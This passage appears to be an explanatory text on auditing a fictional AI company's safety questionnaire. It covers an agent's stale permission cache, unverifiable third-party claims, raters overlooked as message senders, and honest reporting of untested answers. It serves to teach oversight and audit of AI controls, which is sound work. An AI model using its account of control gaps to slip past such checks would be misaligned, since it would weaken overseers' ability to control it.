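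Tarnside's closing test used an account that had always had limited rights, and the agent passed. To save time, the agent stored each customer's permissions for up to two days. Nobody lied about the permissions, but the engineers hadn't considered that a customer's rights might be reduced during that period. Tarnside should therefore add the new question to the form and include an account with recently reduced rights in the closing test.

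The laboratory's answer may be correct. Tarnside ran its own test with a harmless design, and every unapproved order failed. But the laboratory is another firm, and Tarnside's reviewers have no right of entry under its contract. At the next renewal, Tarnside can ask for a clause that allows one outside test a year. Until then, Tarnside has the same evidence for this answer as it had before the review.

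The raters came up by chance, when a reviewer asked an accountant which outsiders the company paid each month. Tarnside's questions about messages and filters referred to customers, and the contractor row on its map covered people who could reach the weights, data or tools. Everyone thought of the raters as people who read answers, although they also type the requests that produce them. The new question covers anyone who can send a message, so it should also include other groups that aren't called "customers". Tarnside should then check the form's other questions for the word "customer", since they may contain the same mistake.

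#### Counting the results

Suppose the reviewers confirm nine of the 24 answers, contradict three and leave 12 untested. Tarnside's managers might tell their board that external reviewers found only three errors, which would be true but misleading because the reviewers tested only half the answers.

The reviewers checked 12 of the 24 answers and found 9 right, or 75%. The share of right answers across the whole questionnaire could be anywhere from 38% (9 of 24), if all the untested answers are wrong, to 88% (21 of 24), if they are all right. The board should see this range. Tarnside can't assume that 75% of the untested answers are right unless the reviewers picked the questions at random. These reviewers started with the questions that worried them most, so the rest may be better. They may also be worse, if the reviewers left them out because the evidence was hard to get.

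Tarnside should leave "never asked" findings out of both totals, since there was no answer to mark, then report them separately and track their number each year. A falling number may mean that the questionnaire now covers more of the system, or that the reviewers have grown used to the company and look in the same places. Changing reviewers every few years would help show which explanation is right.

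Tarnside also keeps the old answers beside the corrected ones, as METR did with the two versions of its review. Without the old answers, next year's reviewers would assume that the form had always included the question about raters.
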